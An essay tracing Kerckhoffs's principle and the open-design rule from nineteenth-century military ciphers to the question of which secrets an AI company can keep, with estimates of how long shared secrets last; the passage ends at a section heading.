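# Kerckhoffs's Principle and Open Design Beyond Cryptography: Can an Organization's Security Survive Being Known?

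## From nineteenth-century ciphers to the open-design rule

Kerckhoffs's principle is a rule of cryptography that a cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The key is a small secret, such as a word or a number, that the correspondents choose separately from the method and can replace quickly. Everything else, including the way of scrambling the letters, the printed tables and the machine, is the system. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris, set out the principle in a French military journal in 1883. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, computer scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, turned it into a general rule for computer systems, which they called open design. Security specialists cite both when arguing against "security through obscurity", which means relying on attackers not knowing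 how a system works.

Organizations protect things with locks, guards, passwords, network layouts and staff who know how these fit together. It is much less clear whether they could survive an enemy knowing all this, because it is hard to say which parts of a company are the key and which are the system. Kerckhoffs faced a version of this difficulty himself, since he wanted to protect an army's correspondence.

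### A cipher for a whole army

In *La cryptographie militaire*, Kerckhoffs illustrates the split between system and key with the word Champigny. Numbering its letters in alphabetical order (A is 1, C is 2, G is 3 and so on) turns the word into 241685379. The correspondents use that number to fix the order of the letters in a substitute alphabet, and write their message in it. The procedure is the system and the word is the key, which two officers can change in a minute. The cipher is weak, however. By Kerckhoffs's count, about one letter in five in French is an E, so anyone who knows the procedure can find the most common character in the message, write E under it and work out the other letters from there.

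Kerckhoffs wrote the article because the French trusted ciphers of about this quality. During the Russo-Turkish war, he reports, a military attaché's enciphered dispatch reached the war ministry on a Sunday, when the head of the cipher office was away. The minister did not have the key, so he asked his son, a staff officer, to try without it. His son deciphered the dispatch in a few hours.

At that time, with rare exceptions, only commanders in chief in the French army wrote in cipher. General Lewal, a former head of the war college, wanted to issue one to the generals, the heads of regiments and services, and every commander of a column or a post, in peacetime as well as in war. Kerckhoffs thought Lewal was right, and much of his argument follows from that. A few people who need to exchange letters for a short while can pick almost any ingenious trick. An army needs a method that will govern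 its commanders' correspondence for an unlimited time, and those commanders cannot change their conventions whenever they like. Nor should they carry any object or paper that would help the enemy read an intercepted dispatch. For this second case he set six requirements:

1. The system must be impossible to break in practice, if not in mathematics.
2. It must not need secrecy, and its capture by the enemy must do no harm.
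3. The correspondents must be able to pass on the key and remember it without written notes, and to change it at will.
4. It must work over the telegraph.
5. It must be portable, and one person must be able to operate it.
6. It must be easy to use, without mental strain or a long list of rules.

The second is what people now call Kerckhoffs's principle.

Kerckhoffs wrote that everyone accepted the last three of his six requirements but that the first three were in dispute. His opponents argued that a wartime order matters for only three or four hours, so a cipher that takes that long to break is good enough, and that an army can always change the key. He replied that some messages stay sensitive for much longer, such as a report from the commander of a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it. He added that once the enemy has broken one message, they can immediately read any later message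 in the same key, whichever officer sent it.

Kerckhoffs was more sceptical about changing keys than most people who cite him. He called the ability to change them an essential condition of any system, but in the same sentence he also called it a deceptive advantage that nobody should count on through the mishaps of a long campaign. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, their preface to an English edition, think modern readers often forget the key-replacement clause of the third requirement.

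Kerckhoffs then turns to secrecy, which he considers the main defect of every cipher system in use. He specifies that "secret" refers to the material part of the system, not the key. The material part includes the tables, the dictionaries, and any mechanical device the users need. An army can give a system that depends on hiding these things only to a few people, in effect the commanders in chief. Even if clerks and subordinates are honest, he adds, the enemy could capture a system held by too many people in any engagement where one of them is present.

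Kerckhoffs did not put his reasoning into numbers, but a simple calculation illustrates it. Suppose that no officer is a traitor, but each one who carries the code book has a 1 percent chance of losing it in a given battle, independently of the others. With *n* officers, the chance that at least one copy goes missing is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 5 percent for five commanders in chief and about 87 percent for two hundred commanders of columns and posts, and the enemy needs only one copy. Kerckhoffs's argument was already about organizations, because the risk to the secret grows with the number of people who need it to do their jobs, and a cleverer code book does not reduce that risk.

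Kerckhoffs condemned the French army's code dictionary on this ground alone. The dictionary was a book that replaced words and whole phrases with groups of digits. He also rejected for war a device he rather admired, the Austrian colonel Fleissner's improved grille, because it absolutely required secrecy. The grille was a metal plate with holes through which the writer entered the letters of a message, turning the plate as he went. Kerckhoffs wrote that Fleissner's improvements seemed to have made it unbreakable. He also cited a theft during Napoleon's war in Spain, when a Spaniard stole Marshal Suchet's cipher and used it to help his countrymen retake Mequinenza and Lérida.

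Kerckhoffs's advice to the war ministry went further than his second requirement. He wanted it to give up secret methods and accept only a procedure that military schools could teach openly, that their students could share with anyone, and that neighbouring countries could copy. He argued partly that officers who had learned to break ciphers would stop making the blunders that give away the key of even the best one. He also defended his own exposure of French weaknesses, comparing himself to a pamphleteer who had published the keys to royalist ciphers in 1793, and did not believe he was acting as a bad citizen. His evidence consists of anecdotes and of ciphers that he broke on the page. The broken ciphers are strong evidence that those systems were weak, but his claim that a secret system will sooner or later be lost if too many people hold it rests mostly on common sense.

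### "The enemy knows the system"

In the 1940s Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, stated the principle in its shortest form, "the enemy knows the system". He published the theory behind it in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (Shannon, 1949), which grew out of a report he wrote in 1945 that was classified Confidential (Diffie, 2015).

Shannon granted that the assumption is pessimistic. He thought it safe for that reason, and realistic in the long run, because the users of any system must expect the enemy to find it out eventually. He also had a more interesting answer to the complaint that real enemies often do not know which cipher they face. In his theory one can combine two secrecy systems R and S by what he called weighted addition:

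T = pR + qS, where p + q = 1.

The sender chooses between two secrecy systems, R and S, with probabilities p and q, and enciphers with the one chosen. This procedure is itself a single secrecy system, T. An enemy who cannot tell whether the message is in R or in S is therefore in the same position as one who knows T completely but lacks its key, which is slightly longer because it includes the choice of system. Hiding the method among *n* equally likely candidates adds log₂ *n* bits to the key. For three candidates that is about 1.6 bits, while a common modern key has 128. Having to try three methods multiplies the enemy's work by at most about three, whereas each additional bit of key doubles it.

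The calculation assumes that the enemy can list the candidates. This is usually a fair assumption for ciphers, but less obviously so for a company's arrangements, because an outsider may have no idea what to list.

Kerckhoffs accepted that his requirements ruled out a mathematically unbreakable system, and he asked only for one that was unbreakable in practice. Shannon later proved that a cipher can be mathematically unbreakable even when the system is fully known, provided that the key is random, at least as long as the message, and never reused. Nobody can memorize such a key, so the cipher fails Kerckhoffs's third requirement. It still shows that when designers stop trying to hide the system, the difficulty shifts to making, carrying and guarding keys.

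### Baran's spies

Kerckhoffs had not taken disloyalty into account, but it was central to the work of Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. In 1964 RAND published eleven memoranda in which Baran proposed a digital network that would keep carrying military messages after heavy damage. In the ninth, on security, Baran (1964, *On Distributed Communications*) noted that military practice treated every "cleared" person as trustworthy, every uncleared person as a potential spy, and information as either classified or not. He doubted that such binary attitudes were a sound basis for a communications system. He fully expected spies among cleared people, so he designed his system to raise the price of stolen information to an excessive level, a more modest aim than keeping spies out.

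*On Distributed Communications XI Summary Overview* (Baran, 1964), the closing volume of the series, describes a network that treats all traffic as if it were highly classified, with encryption built into the switching equipment. The network also splits each message into blocks that usually travel by different routes, so a spy at one station would see only a fragment, and an eavesdropper who missed the earlier blocks apparently could not read the later ones. The design was meant to let classified and unclassified traffic share the same lines.

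Baran published the whole scheme openly and felt that he had to defend doing so. One chapter is titled "The Paradox of the Secrecy About Secrecy", according to the table of contents reproduced in a mailing-list post, *Baran on Net Security*. A second post, *voice from the past* (1998), quotes the core of his argument. Without the freedom to expose the proposal to "clever minds of diverse interests", Baran wrote, the risk grows that its designers have overlooked significant weak points. He concluded that frank and open discussion was to the American side's own advantage. Kerckhoffs wanted a system whose loss would do no harm, whereas Baran wanted strangers to examine the system before anyone relied on it.

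He listed among the network's disadvantages that the people responsible for approving secrecy arrangements had not yet reviewed it, and that his analysis drew only on the open literature "plus a little common sense". Nobody had built all the hardware, or even fully designed it. The memoranda therefore record what he expected outside scrutiny to find, before he had received much of it.

### Saltzer and Schroeder's rule

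By the early 1970s, many people with different rights were using the same computer at once. In one of Saltzer and Schroeder's examples, an airline booking agent may enter and cancel reservations but should not be able to print the list of everyone on the flight. Their 1975 paper, "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems", is a tutorial on how to build a protection mechanism, their term for the part of the machine that enforces such limits. According to Smith (2012), who revisited the paper's principles, it grew out of Saltzer's 1974 overview of the security of Multics, an early multi-user system.

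Saltzer and Schroeder offered eight design principles because nobody knew how to prove a large system secure. Preventing *all* unauthorized use is a negative requirement, so a proof would have to show that the designers had anticipated every possible threat. In every penetration exercise Saltzer and Schroeder knew of on general-purpose systems, users had managed to write programs that obtained information without authorization. The principles were supposed to make flaws fewer and less serious. Saltzer and Schroeder said that they were not absolute rules and served best as warnings that a design that breaks one needs a careful second look.

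Open design is the fourth of the eight principles. The design should not be secret, and the mechanism should depend on potential attackers lacking particular keys or passwords, which are easier to protect, rather than on their ignorance. Saltzer and Schroeder cited Baran's memorandum as authority for the principle and gave three reasons.

The first is that separating the mechanism from its keys lets many reviewers examine the mechanism without fear that the review will compromise it. This removes an obstacle to Baran's argument, because a reviewer who never learns the key can't give away anything vital. The second is that a sceptical user can check that the system is adequate before trusting it. The third is that secrecy is unrealistic for any widely distributed system. Kerckhoffs made the same point about a code book shared among officers, whereas here the system is shared among computer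 installations. As *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026) observes of the case against obscurity in general, these are claims about economics and human behaviour more than about computers, and they can hold in one setting and fail in another. The third, for instance, is weaker for a guard rota that exists in one building, although everyone on the rota still knows it.

In a footnote to the rule, Saltzer and Schroeder noted that open design was not universally accepted, especially by people used to military security. Those people generally agreed that a mechanism should not *depend* on ignorance, but some would still keep the design secret because doing so may make penetration significantly harder and, above all, increase the risk of detection. An intruder who doesn't know the design makes mistakes that someone may notice.

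The objection is sensible, and the three reasons do not refute it. The paper suggests why it is hard to settle when it discusses the "work factor", another idea from physical security, which compares the effort needed to get past a mechanism with the attacker's resources. The work factor can be calculated for a password. There are 456,976 possible passwords of four letters, and a machine that tries a million a second gets through them in under half a second. But attackers mostly defeat protection mechanisms by finding an error in them. Nobody can reliably estimate how long that search will take, even with the design in hand, so nobody can say how much longer it would take if the design were secret.

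Saltzer and Schroeder, whose paper made open design famous, considered only mechanisms inside the computer, a limit that people who quote the rule rarely mention. Outside the computer, they wrote, contracts, ignorance or barbed wire fences may supply some of the protection an owner needs. They therefore accepted ignorance as a legitimate help and did not claim that the rule applied to protections outside the computer.

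### Tolerating disclosure and publishing

Designing a system to withstand disclosure does not require disclosing it. Petitcolas (2023) rightly writes in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* that everything except the keys "should be considered public knowledge", which means the designer must assume the enemy has the plans. The owner decides separately whether to publish them. An intelligence service can therefore classify a cipher built to survive capture and still fully comply with Kerckhoffs's second requirement.

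The classic texts differ on whether a design should be published or only has to stay secure if it becomes known. Kerckhoffs required only that a system tolerate disclosure, but in his advice to the ministry he called for open teaching. Saltzer and Schroeder's wording, that the design "should not be secret", reads like a demand for publication, although their footnote treats not depending on secrecy as the part on which almost everyone agreed. Smith's textbook restates the rule as calling for a mechanism "whose design doesn't need to be secret". He says this repeats the 1975 principle, but it is a little weaker and closer to Kerckhoffs's requirement.

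Keeping quiet about how a system works may well make it harder to attack, even when it already has the best protection available, since an intruder must first work out what is there. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) accepts this as technically correct and adds that the principles do not require disclosing every detail. It warns against relying on obscurity as the main protection, which creates a false sense of security. The military practitioners in the footnote take roughly the same position. Publication can add the review that Baran wanted, and an owner who is prepared for disclosure but never publishes the design has to get that review some other way or go without it.

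Applying the principle also depends on what counts as "the design". In Kerckhoffs's day, as *Increased security through open source* (2008) points out, a cipher's design and its implementation were almost the same thing. Now the design may be a published standard and the implementation a very large body of code that is hard to get right, and the paper raises the question of whether the principle also covers the code. An organization also has site details, such as which standard product it bought, where the cameras point, and who holds which permission this week. None of the classic statements of the principle was written with such details in mind, and they cause most of the difficulty in applying it to a company.

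### Into textbooks and standards

By Smith's account, most of the eight principles from 1975 were included in the US Defense Department's computer security standard, known as the Orange Book, and several textbooks covered the list in detail. In 2012, he counted open design among the five that still thrived. He thought practitioners had largely given up on simplicity, on checking every access, and on making security comfortable for users.

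His best example of the rule's success is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the cipher that the US government adopted after an open process in which it published the tests and analyses behind its choice. The National Security Agency had resisted open cipher designs for decades but now uses AES for classified information. The example is impressive, but it is also about as favourable to the rule as an example can be, because AES is a single mathematical procedure, identical everywhere, with a short key that users can change.

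Saltzer returned to the principles in a 2009 textbook with Frans Kaashoek. They presented open design as a principle for computer systems in general and added a companion, "minimize secrets", under which secrets should be few, changeable and hard to guess. Petitcolas draws the same lesson from Kerckhoffs's second and third requirements taken together, since any secret is a place where a system may break. Smith gives the example of a late-1990s fighter-jet project whose designers ignored this lesson. The project needed dozens of separately managed cryptographic keys because they had added rules piecemeal to keep data apart. Each secret was a proper key, but there were too many for the organization to handle, and Smith calls the result a management nightmare.

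Official bodies adopted the rule less consistently. In 1991 the US National Research Council recommended a standard set of security principles. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its international counterpart then produced high-level lists that, according to Smith, people have largely abandoned. The curriculum standards that the US government used to certify security courses mention principles in the abstract. Smith found a few of the 1975 ideas scattered through them, notably least privilege (giving each person only the access the job needs) and the division of sensitive tasks between two people, but he does not name open design among them. NIST did include open design in its 2008 guide to server security, advising administrators that security should not depend on the secrecy of the implementation or its components. This advice covers program code, at least for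 servers, but does not address guard rotas.

### What an AI developer protects

The main targets for theft at a company that trains advanced AI models are its model weights and its algorithmic insights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Algorithmic insights are the knowledge of how to train better models, which is held in code, in documents and in the heads of the staff. The possible thieves range from bored amateurs to foreign intelligence services, so no single standard of protection makes sense. In 2024 RAND, the institute where Baran had worked sixty years earlier, published a report that sorts protection for model weights into five security levels according to the attacker each should stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, and SL2 opportunistic professional criminals. SL3 should stop organized cybercrime groups and insiders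 who misuse their legitimate access or are forced to misuse it. SL4 should withstand the routine operations of the leading state hacking agencies, and SL5 the top-priority operations of the most capable states. From SL3 upwards, a developer has to plan as Baran did, for an opponent who may already work there and know how the organization operates.

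## What separates a key from a system

An employee of an AI company knows where the doors are, who administers the computers and roughly when the guards change shift, without having stolen anything. How much this should worry the company depends partly on how quickly it could make the knowledge useless, which would take a long time for most of these facts. The users of a cipher are better off, because cryptographers have moved everything that has to stay secret into the key, which can be replaced quickly.

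### Why cipher keys make good secrets

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2004) pointed out in *The Non-Security of Secrecy* that algorithms make "terrible secrets". An algorithm takes years to design and check, and everyone who builds or repairs a program containing it can read it. But a computer can pick a new key at random in a fraction of a second.

A cipher key has several separate advantages at once, so cryptographers seldom need to tell them apart. An organization's secrets usually have some of them and lack others. Five questions help to sort them:

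1. How hard is the secret to guess?
2. How many people must know it?
3. How fast can its owner replace it?
4. Will the owner notice that it has leaked?
5. Does its loss harm one site, or every site with the same arrangement?

People who manage cryptographic keys already ask some of these questions. Cryptomathic's *Overview of NIST Key Management Recommendations on Key Types and Crypto Periods*, a software vendor's summary of official US guidance, lists factors that affect how long a key should stay in use, including the number of copies, the number of machines that share the key, and staff turnover. A key on five hundred machines is therefore a worse secret than an equally long key on a single machine.

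### Guessing

A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A machine that tried a trillion a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to get through them all. An attacker faces a search that long only if the owner chose the key at random, because otherwise the attacker can try the likelier values first. People rarely choose at random when left to themselves. *Homeland Insecurity*, Charles Mann's 2002 magazine profile of Schneier, mentions a survey of 1,200 British office workers in which almost half had used their own name, or the name of a pet or relative, as a password.

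Suppose that an experienced attacker can list 1,000 plausible network designs for a company of a certain size, all equally likely. By Shannon's formula, the attacker's uncertainty about which one the company uses is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. If each design takes an hour to rule out, the attacker needs six weeks at most.

Even 10 bits is too high an estimate, because companies buy from the same suppliers and hire engineers with the same training. If half of them use one popular design and the rest are spread evenly over the other 999, the average uncertainty drops to about 6 bits, and an attacker who guesses the popular design first is right half the time.

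An attacker can also learn a network piece by piece. Someone who finds one server can look for its neighbours, whereas a guess that gets 127 of a key's 128 bits right fails without revealing how close it was. If a network map consisted of 20 yes-or-no facts, an attacker guessing them all at once would have to choose among about a million maps, but checking them one at a time would take 20 steps. Counting bits therefore tends to overstate how hard an organization's secrets are to discover.

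### How long a shared secret lasts

The calculation for Kerckhoffs's code books extends to secrets that people keep for years. If each of *N* people leaks a secret with probability *p* in a year, independently of the others, it survives *t* years with probability

(1 − p)ᴺᵗ.

The exponent counts person-years. If *p* is 0.1 percent, about one person in a thousand leaks each year. A design known to 1,500 staff accumulates 1,500 person-years in its first year and has about a 22 percent chance of staying secret that long. A key that three people hold and replace every three months accumulates only three quarters of a person-year before it expires, and has about a 99.9 percent chance of staying secret until then. Over five years, the design is almost certain to leak, while the chance that none of the twenty successive keys leaks is still about 98.5 percent. If a key does leak, the thief can use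 it for three months at most.

The 0.1 percent is only an illustration, and real figures are scarce. Arvin Quist used publicly reported spy cases to estimate that about one in 100,000 people with a security clearance deliberately passes secrets to a foreign government. Including every press leak in Washington would raise the figure to between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. Quist did not say what period these rates cover, and thought they might be accurate to within a factor of ten. The estimates are in *Classification Duration Based on the Probability of Unauthorized Disclosure*, an appendix to a handbook on US security classification that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) hosts online.

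Quist thought the main danger on a large project might be colleagues who discuss work in the cafeteria or the carpool and reveal something within earshot of a stranger. The number of possible pairs among *N* people is N(N − 1)/2, so ten times as many people make about a hundred times as many pairs. A thousand people in one small community form 499,500 pairs, but only 49,500 if they work in ten isolated groups of a hundred. Quist granted that nobody on a project of 10,000 meets all the others, so the number of pairs who meet grows more slowly at that size.

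Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, set out to show that a faked moon landing or a hidden cure for cancer would have come out by now. To estimate *p*, he took three scandals that did come out and counted how many people might have known and for how long. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each story broke. For the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme (30,000 people, six years), this gives at least 4.1 leaks per million people a year. The Tuskegee experiment, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated (6,700 people, 25 years), gives nearly the same figure. The FBI's faulty forensic work (500 people, six years) gives about 245 per million.

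The table puts these estimates into the simple formula, treating Quist's rate as a yearly one.

| Source of *p* | *p* per person per year | Design known to 1,500 survives one year | Same design survives five years | Key held by three survives three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grimes, PRISM | 0.0004% | 99.4% | 97% | over 99.99% |
| FAS (Quist), spies only | 0.001% | 98.5% | 93% | over 99.99% |
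| Grimes, FBI laboratory | 0.025% | 69% | 16% | 99.98% |
| Illustration | 0.1% | 22% | 0.06% | 99.9% |

On the lowest estimates, a design that 1,500 people know is quite a durable secret. But Grimes's figures are weak evidence, as the philosopher Kurtis Hagen (2022) argues in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*. Grimes deliberately counted whole institutions, although far fewer people can have known, to get a lower bound on *p*. If only 300 of the NSA's 30,000 staff had known about PRISM, the estimate would be a hundred times higher, at about 0.04 percent. Hagen also points out that all three cases are secrets that came out. Leaving out the secrets that never did, which nobody can count, would make the estimate too high. There is no good way to tell which error is larger.

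Hagen also discusses an objection by another philosopher, M Dentith, that none of the three whistleblowers had taken part in the conspiracy he exposed. Hagen thinks the objection only partly succeeds, since all three worked inside the institutions concerned. The point is still useful for a company, because it suggests that *N* should include everyone who could find out the secret, not only those who officially know it. The scandals also differ from a company's secrets in that the people who exposed them wanted the public to know. Nobody has a moral reason to leak a guard rota, but for the same reason people are less careful with it.

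Former staff also count among the people who know a design. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixes Grimes's equations for groups that grow or shrink, but the estimates above still stand because they assume a constant group. In a company, the number of people who have known the design mostly grows. If a company has 1,500 staff and replaces 15 percent of them each year, 2,625 people will have known an unchanged design after five years. But when someone who holds a password leaves, the company can cancel it the same day.

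The formula's weakest assumption is that people leak independently, an assumption Grimes spelled out when he restated his model in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. In practice, one stolen folder or one round of layoffs can cause many people to leak at once. Suppose that nobody leaks in nine years out of ten, but that in the tenth each person has a 1 percent chance of leaking. Each person's average chance is still 0.1 percent a year, but the design's chance of staying secret through a given year rises from 22 percent to about 90, while the key's hardly moves from 99.9. Nobody can confidently estimate how long a widely shared design will stay secret, whereas the estimate for the key changes little under almost any reasonable assumption.

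Official judgments about how long secrets last vary just as much. The Defense Science Board (1970), a panel of scientists advising the Pentagon, guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for perhaps five years on average, and advised against relying on the secrecy of vital information for more than one year. FAS's *Security Classification of Information*, a chapter of Quist's handbook, contrasts this with the view of Vannevar Bush, who thought such claims contradicted the facts. He cited American work on detecting submarines, which stayed secret for years and helped in the Second World War.

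### Replacement, notice and spread

Whitfield Diffie, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, asked what an owner can do once a secret is out. If the secret is a key, the owner changes it. If it is a cryptographic system or an operating system, Diffie (2003) wrote in *Decrypting the secret to strong security*, "you're stuck" until you have paid for a new one. His rule was that a secret its owner cannot readily change should count as a vulnerability.

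A secret can be hard to guess and also hard to replace. Nobody could guess a thumbprint, but Schneier points out in *Homeland Insecurity* that a bank can replace a customer's stolen card number but not their thumb. Other secrets don't need replacing because they expire. The route of a shipment of nuclear material is sensitive until the shipment arrives. After that, according to FAS, it is usually sensitive only if it would reveal a pattern.

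The owner of a secret often doesn't know when to replace it, because a thief can copy it and leave the original in place. Diffie notes that the combatants in the Second World War were very successful at keeping their cipher systems from the public, but far less successful at keeping them from the enemy. Cryptographic keys can also be copied unnoticed, but their owners can change them on a schedule, whether or not anything seems wrong. A company won't rebuild its network every three months in case someone has copied the map.

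A stolen key reveals nothing about messages enciphered with a different key. Adam Shostack, a security specialist, once described this property as the essence of Kerckhoffs's principle, but later called that a "great mis-statement" in a blog post on open design (Shostack, in *Friday Star Wars*). The property is still valuable, and many site details share it. One building's guard rota doesn't help an intruder enter another, whereas a flaw in a lock that a company has fitted everywhere lets an intruder into every building it owns.

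### Seven secrets

The next table applies the five questions to an imaginary AI company with 1,500 staff. A signing key is a number the company uses to mark its software as genuine, so that other computers will accept it. Alarm thresholds are settings such as how much data someone may copy before the security team gets an alert. A vetting rule determines what in an applicant's past leads to a closer look or a rejection. The entries are rough judgments, and a real company could differ on any of them.

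| Secret | How hard to guess | Who must know | Time to replace | Is a leak noticed? | What a leak exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password | Very hard if random, easy if it is a pet's name | One person | Minutes | Rarely | One account, or several if the owner reuses it |
| Signing key | Practically impossible | A handful | Hours to make, weeks until every device rejects the old one | Often only after misuse | Everything that trusts the key |
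| Alarm thresholds | Possible by trial, with some risk of setting off an alarm | About 20 | Hours | Rarely | One company's monitoring |
| Guard rota | A week or two of watching | About 50 | Days | Rarely | One building |
| Network map | Piece by piece, once inside | 100 to 200 | Months or years | Rarely | One company's whole network |
| Vetting rule | Partly, from the questions applicants get | Recruiters and managers | Weeks, but with no effect on people already hired | Rarely | Every appointment made under the rule |
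| List of administrators | Mostly, from job titles and public profiles | Much of the staff | Years | Rarely | The people worth deceiving or bribing |

No single row separates the keys from the system. The signing key is a key in the strict sense, yet its loss does the widest damage and withdrawing it is slow. The guard rota is a sort of weak key. It is quick to change and its exposure harms only one building, but fifty people know it and anyone who can see the gate can work it out. The list of administrators resembles part of the system on nearly every count, since a company can't replace its administrators whenever the list gets out.

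Owners can make some secrets more like keys. If the supervisor draws up the rota a day ahead and shows it only to the guards on duty, fewer people know it and it goes out of date sooner. No similar change would make a network map work like a password.

In his newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, Schneier (2002) describes a similar continuum. The exact settings of a computer network's firewall and intrusion alarms are more secret than the devices' positions, which are more secret than their brands. Cryptographers can compress all their secrets into one key because their subject is mathematical. An airline has dozens of potential secrets, such as how to get onto the tarmac, how the cockpit door is built and how the bomb detectors are set. Different groups of people know each one. Schneier sees no way to compress these secrets and concludes that airline security is inherently fragile.

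### Fewer secrets, or faster ones

Schneier draws much the same rule from this as Saltzer and Kaashoek do, which is to minimize the number of secrets in a security system. In *Homeland Insecurity*, the rule is that every secret creates a potential failure point.

In the newsletter, Schneier limited the rule to systems that break when any one secret is lost. The arithmetic supports the rule for such systems. If an airline depends on twelve secrets, each with a 95 percent chance of lasting the year, the chance that all twelve last is only 54 percent. But a second secret helps when an intruder needs both. If each has a 5 percent chance of leaking, independently of the other, the chance that both leak is 0.25 percent.

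Counting is also misleading when a company divides up its secrets. Suppose it has a hundred servers, and any password has a 1 percent chance of leaking in a year. With one master password, the company has a 1 percent chance of losing all hundred servers. With a hundred separate passwords, it has a 63 percent chance of losing at least one. The average loss is one server a year in both cases. A strict count favours the master password, but most companies would rather have separate passwords because they can recover from losing one server. How far a company can divide its secrets depends on how many people can manage, as Smith's fighter-jet project found.

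Shostack instead reads Kerckhoffs as saying that security must not rely on the secrecy of anything that is hard to change. In his example, the lord of a castle can change the times and routes of the patrols overnight, but not the position of the walls or the source of the water. Besiegers will eventually learn about the walls and the water, so the castle has to be safe even then.

This is a slightly loose reading of Kerckhoffs, since it joins his second requirement to the key-changing clause of his third, but it is good practical advice. The Defense Science Board had similarly written in 1970 that the best protection for a secret military operational plan is to change the pattern of operations frequently.

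### Slow secrets worth keeping

Both rules are difficult to apply to secrets that are hard to change but that no sensible owner would give away, such as the locations of mines in a minefield. Schneier says that the exact placement of the mines is certainly part of the "key". By Shostack's standard it looks more like the castle wall, since moving mines is slow and dangerous. They disagree because they define a key differently. Schneier includes anything that has to stay secret for the system to work, even if it makes a bad key, while Shostack includes only what the owner can easily change. Both would call a minefield fragile because it depends on a secret that its owner can hardly replace, but an army may still have no better option.

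An unrepaired weakness is a more ordinary case. A company that discovers a faulty lock on a server room may need a month to replace it, and until then it relies on nobody else finding out. The Defense Science Board thought it essential to restrict information about major weaknesses, particularly before the remedies are complete, but warned that the restriction must not lead people to overlook the problem or leave it unrepaired. The company is in a bad position, as Shostack's rule implies, but the rule does not require it to announce the fault.

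Some slow secrets are worth keeping because they are easy to keep and cause the enemy some trouble. Steve Bellovin, in a comment included in a wiki article on Kerckhoffs's principle, gives the example of Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War. The wiring between its keyboard and rotors was a fixed part of the machine rather than part of the key, but the British were delayed because they didn't know it. The Germans lost nothing by keeping the wiring secret, though it would have been a mistake to use weaker keys because of it.

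Model weights correspond to the message in Kerckhoffs's scheme, not the key, because they are what the security protects. A company can't replace a stolen model the way it replaces a password, but neither Schneier's rule nor Shostack's implies that it should publish its models or stop having valuable ones. The rules concern the measures that protect the weights, and how many of those measures would still work if a thief knew about them.

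### Design or implementation

Even for software, specialists disagree about whether the principle covers the code as well as the design. In *Increased security through open source*, Jaap-Henk Hoepman and Bart Jacobs, computer scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands, asked whether it does and answered "absolutely!".

Hoepman and Jacobs distinguish between security, exposure and risk, which people often confuse. They define security by the number and severity of a program's flaws. Exposure is the likelihood of a successful attack, which also depends on whether attackers know about the flaws. Risk combines exposure with the damage an attack would do. Publishing the code adds no flaws, so security initially stays the same while exposure rises. Hoepman and Jacobs expect exposure to fall again later, because users can find and repair flaws without waiting for the manufacturer. They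 cite evidence that fixes for open-source software come out almost twice as fast as for closed software.

They also doubt that code stays secret. Source code for Diebold's voting machines got onto the internet, and researchers found serious programming errors in it. When parts of Microsoft's Windows NT code leaked, someone published an attack based on them within days. Attackers can also find flaws without the source code by taking the finished program apart. The owner of a closed program may therefore believe that its exposure is low when it is not.

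Hoepman and Jacobs list several good arguments against publishing code. Reviewers can usually find the logical errors in a design, but code will still contain bugs however hard anyone looks. The defender has to fix them all because an attacker needs only one. Publication also does not guarantee that a qualified person will read the code. CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, goes further and says that most current systems do have security through obscurity, and that it works, because a flaw that no attacker has discovered is not yet doing any harm. That is true, but these secrets fail the test of replacement because the owner does not know them either, and nobody can change a flaw that nobody has found.

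The Defense Science Board drew the line in nearly the opposite place. It wanted basic research to be open and thought secrecy most worthwhile close to production, for detailed drawings and special manufacturing techniques. The Board mainly wanted to preserve a technical lead over rivals who wanted to build the same weapon, whereas Hoepman and Jacobs wanted to keep intruders out of a program that its users already had. An AI company has both concerns, and its training code can be worth stealing even if it wouldn't help anyone break into the building.

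For an organization, the implementation is largely its site details. The familiar argument that widely shared information will not stay secret, which Hoepman and Jacobs also use, applies easily to these details. The case for publishing applies much less well, because it relies on many users running the same code and pooling their repairs, and nobody else uses a particular company's guard rota or network map. Hoepman and Jacobs also limited their argument to general-purpose computers, saying that different considerations may apply to software built into other equipment, which its owners often cannot easily update. A company's buildings, cabling and working habits are even harder to update.

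## What outside review finds, and when it can work

The early advocates of open design expected strangers to find mistakes that a system's designers had missed. This makes people safer only if five conditions hold. An outsider must be able to examine the system, have a reason to do so, and tell the owner about any flaw. The owner must then repair the flaw, and must do so before an attacker uses it. If each condition held 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only about one time in three.

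### From publication to repair

To examine a system, a reviewer needs a description of it, something to test, and permission to test it. Cryptographers have all three as soon as someone publishes a cipher, because they can program it themselves and attack their own copy. People who study a company's products often lack permission. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Peter Hall, Olivia Mundahl and Sunoo Park of New York University note that terms of service often forbid security research. Even some bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, have such rules.

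Academics look for flaws because they can publish the attacks they find, and others do it for bounties or reputation. It is harder to see why anyone would spend weeks studying one company's visitor procedure.

Someone who finds a flaw has to know whom to tell and trust the owner not to sue. The usual practice is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the owner privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes. Hall, Mundahl and Park think owners have become more welcoming over the decades, although researchers still face legal threats.

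To repair a flaw, the owner needs money, staff and a way to reach every faulty copy. AI tools have made it harder to finish repairs in time. They now find flaws faster than developers can check and repair them, according to *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, so the backlog is growing.

### A flaw caught in time

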